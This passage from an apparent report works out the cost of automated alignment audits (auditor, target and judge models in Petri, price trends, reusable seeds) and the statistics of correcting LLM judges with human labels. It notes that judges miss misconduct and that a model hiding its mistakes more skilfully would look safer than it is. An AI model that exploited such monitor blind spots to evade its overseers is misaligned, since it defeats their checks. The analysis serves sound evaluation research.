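Here *F* is the setup cost and *N* is the number of sessions. The auditor, target and judges use *t*_A, *t*_T and *t*_J tokens per session, at prices *p*_A, *p*_T and *p*_J. People work *h* hours at a wage of *w*. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, while the judge processes the transcript once.

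This example takes its transcript and score counts from Anthropic's Petri 2.0 comparison, where 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. The token counts are assumptions. If a session lasts 30 turns, Petri's default limit, and the conversation grows to 20,000 tokens, the target reads an average of 10,000 tokens per turn. The auditor also rereads its own reasoning, which doubles its average to 20,000. Each judge reads 40,000 tokens per transcript, including the rubric and any abandoned branches. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.

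| Role | Price used | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Sonnet 5.5 | 600,000 | 20,000 | $1.40 |
| Target | Opus 5.5 | 300,000 | 15,000 | $1.50 |
| Three judges | Opus 5.5 | 120,000 | 9,000 | $0.66 |
| Total | | 1,020,000 | 44,000 | $3.56 |

All 362 sessions would cost about $1,290. At Anthropic's list prices for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, two of the reviewers in the original comparison, the same tokens would cost about $1,740. A developer running its own models pays for computing power rather than paying list prices, so these figures apply better to an outside auditor.

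In this example, a fourth judge would add only $80, while a third auditor would add 181 sessions and about $640. But a judge can cost more than the work it grades. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, and a judge checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the agent's work at about $400 a paper. Grading cost $66 a paper with a small judge, o3-mini, and would have cost about $830 with the larger o1.

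Now add the people. Suppose they earn $100 an hour, spend 40 hours preparing seeds and read one transcript in ten, at an hour each. For the next generation, the price of tokens halves but transcripts become three times as long. They could grow because each turn is longer or because there are more turns:

| | First review | Half the price, longer turns | Half the price, more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
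| Setup | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Models | $1,290 | $1,930 | $4,540 |
| Reading by people | $3,600 | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Total | $8,890 | $16,730 | $19,340 |

If the turns get longer, the models use three times as many tokens at half the price, so they cost 50% more to run. Adding more turns instead costs more, because the auditor and target reread the conversation at each turn. With three times as many turns and, on average, three times as much text to reread at each one, they read nine times as much in total.

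Caching reduces this problem. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges a fraction of the normal price when the model rereads it, 10% for Sonnet 5.5 and 5% for Opus 5.5. With caching, the models would cost about $550 in the first review and $1,030 in the review with more turns. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, which suits judging but not a live conversation. Neither discount shortens the time people need to read a transcript.

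Even with free setup, both later reviews would cost more than the first. If the company instead kept human reading at 36 hours and reused all its seeds, the review with longer turns would cost only $5,530. But people would then read 12 of the 362 transcripts instead of 36, which would be a much weaker check on the judges.

### How fast prices fall

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops were recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

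Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a remarkably fast fall in cost, but notes that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. It compares earlier results in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. That brittleness matters for an auditor, which has to handle situations that no benchmark covers.

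The best models haven't become cheaper at anything like these rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that between 2020 and 2026 the token price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.55 years, but flagship prices did not fall steadily. This is partly because models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

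Recent Claude prices fit both trends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices the newest flagship at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, only a fifth less than Fable 5.1's $10 and $50. However, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on nearly every benchmark Anthropic lists and costs 60% less per token. The saving on a whole task could be larger or smaller, since the two models may use different numbers of tokens.

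The saving on a review therefore depends on the reviewer. If the company used Model A to review every later model, A's work would soon cost very little, but the capability gap would grow with each generation. Meridian Labs recommends a strong auditor and the strongest available judge, and calls a weak auditor the most common cause of disappointing audits. A company that follows this advice pays close to flagship prices for each review. Cost already limits the choice of judges in research. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges overlook, dropped Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because it was too expensive.

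### Longer sessions and rarer faults

Tokens have become cheaper, but tests now use many more of them. *JudgeLM* (2023), a paper about a model trained to judge answers, reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. In the worked example, a single score costs 22 cents because the judge reads a whole session instead of short answers.

Running the sessions is the larger expense. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 sessions covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per session on average, but according to Hugging Face, running a leading model once through one of the benchmarks, GAIA, could cost $2,829. The $40,000 paid for only one attempt at each task, and eight attempts would cost about $320,000. Repeated attempts can give considerably different results. On another benchmark, an agent's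 success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed all eight times.

Developers can cut the cost of simple question-and-answer tests by choosing a small set of informative questions. On HELM, a broad benchmark from 2022, this gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agents, the best comparable method is to choose tasks of medium difficulty, but this saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5 because each remaining task still needs a long session. A more efficient agent setup can also lower the cost. In one comparison on identical tasks, the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest.

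Target models' sessions are likely to keep growing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents each left a transcript of 100,000 tokens, it would cost $400 for Opus 5.5 to read them all once, which is more than all 1,086 scores cost in the worked example. Investigating a real incident can cost far more. METR and Redwood used roughly $400,000 in API credits on the Hugging Face break-in.

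A developer needs the results of a review before release, so it can't save money by waiting for prices to fall. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), thoroughly testing the newest capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, and by the time the tests become cheap, many users can afford the capabilities too.

Showing that a model behaves well also costs more as models improve, because it takes more sessions to establish a lower rate of misbehaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent sessions, researchers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/*n* of such sessions. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 clean sessions, which would cost about $1,070 at the price in the worked example. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean sessions and about $10,700. If each generation misbehaves a tenth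 as often as the last, the price of a session has to fall tenfold to keep the total cost the same. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the judge misses nothing.

### What the next review can reuse

Reusing earlier work keeps the setup cost down. Creating an alignment test by hand often means building an environment, running the models, reading the transcripts and combining the results, and Anthropic says Petri automates much of this. Petri's original documentation, from the GitHub group safety-research, says researchers can test a new idea in minutes instead of weeks. But some parts of a review last longer than others:

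| Part of the review | What the developer can reuse | What it has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that runs the audit and displays transcripts | Features that model providers no longer allow, such as prefilling |
| Rubrics | Criteria that still fit the new model's behaviour | Criteria that don't cover its new abilities |
| Seeds | Scenarios that the new model finds believable | Scenarios that it recognises as tests or has seen in training |
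| Benchmarks | Tasks that still separate good models from bad ones | Tasks that every model now passes |
| Human labels | Labelled transcripts for comparing judges | Labels that show how a judge does on the new model |

When Anthropic revised the old seeds for Petri 2.0, it improved most of the weak ones by editing them but had to rebuild a few around a new premise, so reusing the seeds reduced the work but didn't eliminate it.

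A test can also become less useful because its answers leak. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found leaked data in one of its agent setups and removed it in December 2025. An earlier study of 17 agent benchmarks found that seven had no *holdout set*, tasks kept secret so that developers can't tune their agents to them. Hugging Face argues that evaluators could save a lot of money by sharing complete results instead of rerunning one another's tests. But publishing complete transcripts of alignment audits would also reveal the scenarios to future models.

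Changing part of the review can add costs for older models too. Meridian Labs warns that scores from different rubrics aren't comparable, so researchers who change a rubric have to apply the new one to every model in the comparison. If they still have the transcripts, rescoring them would cost about $240 per model in the worked example. If they change the auditor or the seeds, they need new sessions at $1,290 per model, or $12,900 to compare a new model with nine older ones.

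Judges trained for the job also become less accurate when they grade newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, each in three ways, to choose the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The answers came from either an older group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, or a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

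Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The new judges were also nearly as good on the older answers, and sometimes better, so a developer could use one judge for both generations. Further training an old judge on the new answers also recovered much of the loss. However, Singh and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem, whereas a developer retraining a judge of honesty needs people to label the new model's transcripts.

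Human graders may also be hard to replace. *EuroExec* (2026) used human experts to grade models' answers on business decisions. The researchers note that extending the benchmark to newer models becomes less feasible over time as they lose access to those experts, and that a new group would give different scores.

### Why old scores don't carry over

Reviewers would have the least work if they assumed that a new model keeps its predecessor's good scores. Fan, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Moving Target* (July 2026), using three successive generations from each of four lines of open models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each of the 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt.

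From one generation to the next, a benchmark score changed by 8.0 percentage points on average, counting rises and falls alike. When Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores stayed the same, chance alone produced an average change of 2.2 points. Of the real changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's score on truthfulness, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

The change in model size explains little of this. Scores still changed by 7.7 points on average when the successor was the same size as its predecessor. But the study covered only models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and four of its five benchmarks were not in their standard form. The simulation also treated some dependent results as independent, so the comparison with chance is approximate. Anthropic and OpenAI can't use these figures to predict how much their own models' scores will change.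 The figures are still a good reason for developers to test each new release before claiming that it is as trustworthy as the last.

Fan and colleagues recommend a new evaluation after any change to a model's weights, size, training method, chat format or way of splitting text into tokens. A developer therefore has to pay for the sessions in the cost formula again, but can reuse much of the setup.

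### How a few human labels correct a judge

A developer may also need new human labels, because a judge's mistakes can depend on which model it is scoring. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a judge grades several better models against its own answers, and each model correctly answers every question that the judge does. A model then loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong, so the judge ranks the models in reverse.

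High agreement with people isn't enough to prevent this. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, its score for a model could be up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further information, researchers could trust its ranking of two models only if the models' true scores differed by more than 30 points.

Researchers can use a small number of human labels to measure the judge's bias and remove it. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 of Model B's transcripts and flags 6.5% of them. People then label a random sample of 400 and find misconduct in 2.5%, while the judge flagged 7% of the same sample. The judge's rate was 4.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the transcripts is 6.5% − 4.5%, or 2%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Unlike the earlier formula, it doesn't require researchers to know the judge's detection and false-alarm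 rates in advance.

How much work this saves depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Let *s* be the human verdict on a transcript (1 for misconduct, 0 for none), *j* the judge's verdict and *n* the number of labels. In the example, researchers subtracted the judge's whole error, but they can also give the judge's verdicts a smaller weight, *λ*. If the judge has scored so many transcripts that its overall rate is practically certain, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

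Var(*s* − *λj*) / *n*

The weight that makes this as small as possible is the covariance of *s* and *j* divided by the variance of *j*. With that weight, the variance becomes:

Var(*s*) × (1 − *ρ*²) / *n*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(*s*) / *n*, so each label used with the judge is worth 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) labels without it. For example, 100 labels with the judge are as useful as 133 without it if the correlation is 0.5, and as useful as 526 if it is 0.9. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no other unbiased method can do better.

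The judge from the earlier review of Model B caught 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. Since only 2% of the transcripts contained misconduct, its correlation with the human verdicts was only 0.43, and each human label used with the judge would be worth 1.22 labels without it. People would have to label about 753 transcripts without the judge, or 616 with it, to estimate the rate of misconduct to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At an hour per label and $100 an hour, the 616 labels would still cost about $61,600, far more than the models cost in the worked example.

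### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also worked out that a judge no more accurate than the target can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many transcripts it scores. They assume that people label a random sample of outputs with yes-or-no verdicts, and that the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the target succeeds (in a safety test, by responding safely). The limit on savings in labels follows because *ρ*² can't exceed one half under these conditions.

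A simple count shows why. Suppose Model B misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, so it succeeds 98% of the time. A judge that is at most 98% accurate makes at least 20 mistakes. If it catches 15 of the 20 real cases, it misses 5, so at least 15 of its mistakes must be false alarms. However many cases it catches, it raises at least as many false alarms, so no more than half its flags are real. In the best case, it catches all 20 and raises 20 false alarms. Then *ρ*² is 0.49, and each label used with the judge is worth 1.96 labels used alone.

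A judge can also have high agreement and save nothing, like the earlier one that cleared every transcript without reading it.

In experiments on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, using a model as a judge often reduced the number of labels needed by much less than the limit allows. The reduction was more than half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues then let a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Fewer labels were then needed, but the reduction was still less than half when the judge evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the limit is a mathematical result and applies to newer models whenever its assumptions hold.

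The limit loosens for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the target, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 2/*ε*. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore reduce the number by a factor of up to 20.

### Which audits the limit applies to

In an audit, a judge can fall under the limit even if it is more capable than the target. What matters is whether the judge makes mistakes more often than the target misbehaves. With a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the judge is no more accurate than the target when the share of transcripts with misconduct is at most:

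*f* / (*d* + *f*)

For the judge of Model B, this is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. The limit therefore applies to most audits that estimate how often a well-behaved model does something wrong, and it becomes harder to avoid as models improve. When 2% of transcripts contain misconduct, a judge that catches 80% of it needs a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. If Model B's successor misbehaves a tenth as often, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.16%.

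The limit doesn't apply when misconduct is common or easy to check. The table compares three audits. The first two use the same judge, and the third uses a program that catches every double payment and raises one false alarm per 1,000 transcripts:

| Audit | Target behaves well | Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misconduct | 98% | 94.7% | 18% |
| Tempting scenarios where half the sessions contain misconduct | 50% | 87.5% | 58% |
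| Rare double payments, checked by a program | 98% | 99.9% | 95% |

The limit also doesn't apply to an audit that needs only one convincing example of sabotage, because such an audit doesn't estimate a rate. The judge can search thousands of transcripts, and people have to confirm only the examples it finds. Petri's scores from 1 to 10 don't directly fit the assumptions either, but they would if a threshold turned each score into a flag.

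Researchers can also reduce the number of labels they need by labeling a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the cleared ones and weighting the results accordingly. With the judge of Model B, this could in theory cut the 753 labels to about 300, of which about 95 would be for flagged transcripts. But the cleared transcripts in the sample would contain fewer than one real case on average, so a single unexpected case could change the estimate a lot. Dorner and colleagues found that correcting judge scores within such groups rarely saved more than half the labels, compared with sampling by group alone.

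Another way to reduce human labelling is to have a model write some of the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves. Experts scored 15 of its 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The researchers call this a real weakness, because most of their agreement figures compare a judge with another model. In an audit, such labels could hide any mistake the judge and the labelling model share.

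A developer could also reuse the judge's error rates from the last review. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that factors the judge's detection and false-alarm rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. But rates from Model A's transcripts may be wrong for Model B's. If B hides its mistakes more skilfully, for example, the judge will miss more of them, and the old rates will make B look safer than it is. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so researchers have to estimate it again for each one. That requires people to label some of the new model's transcripts.
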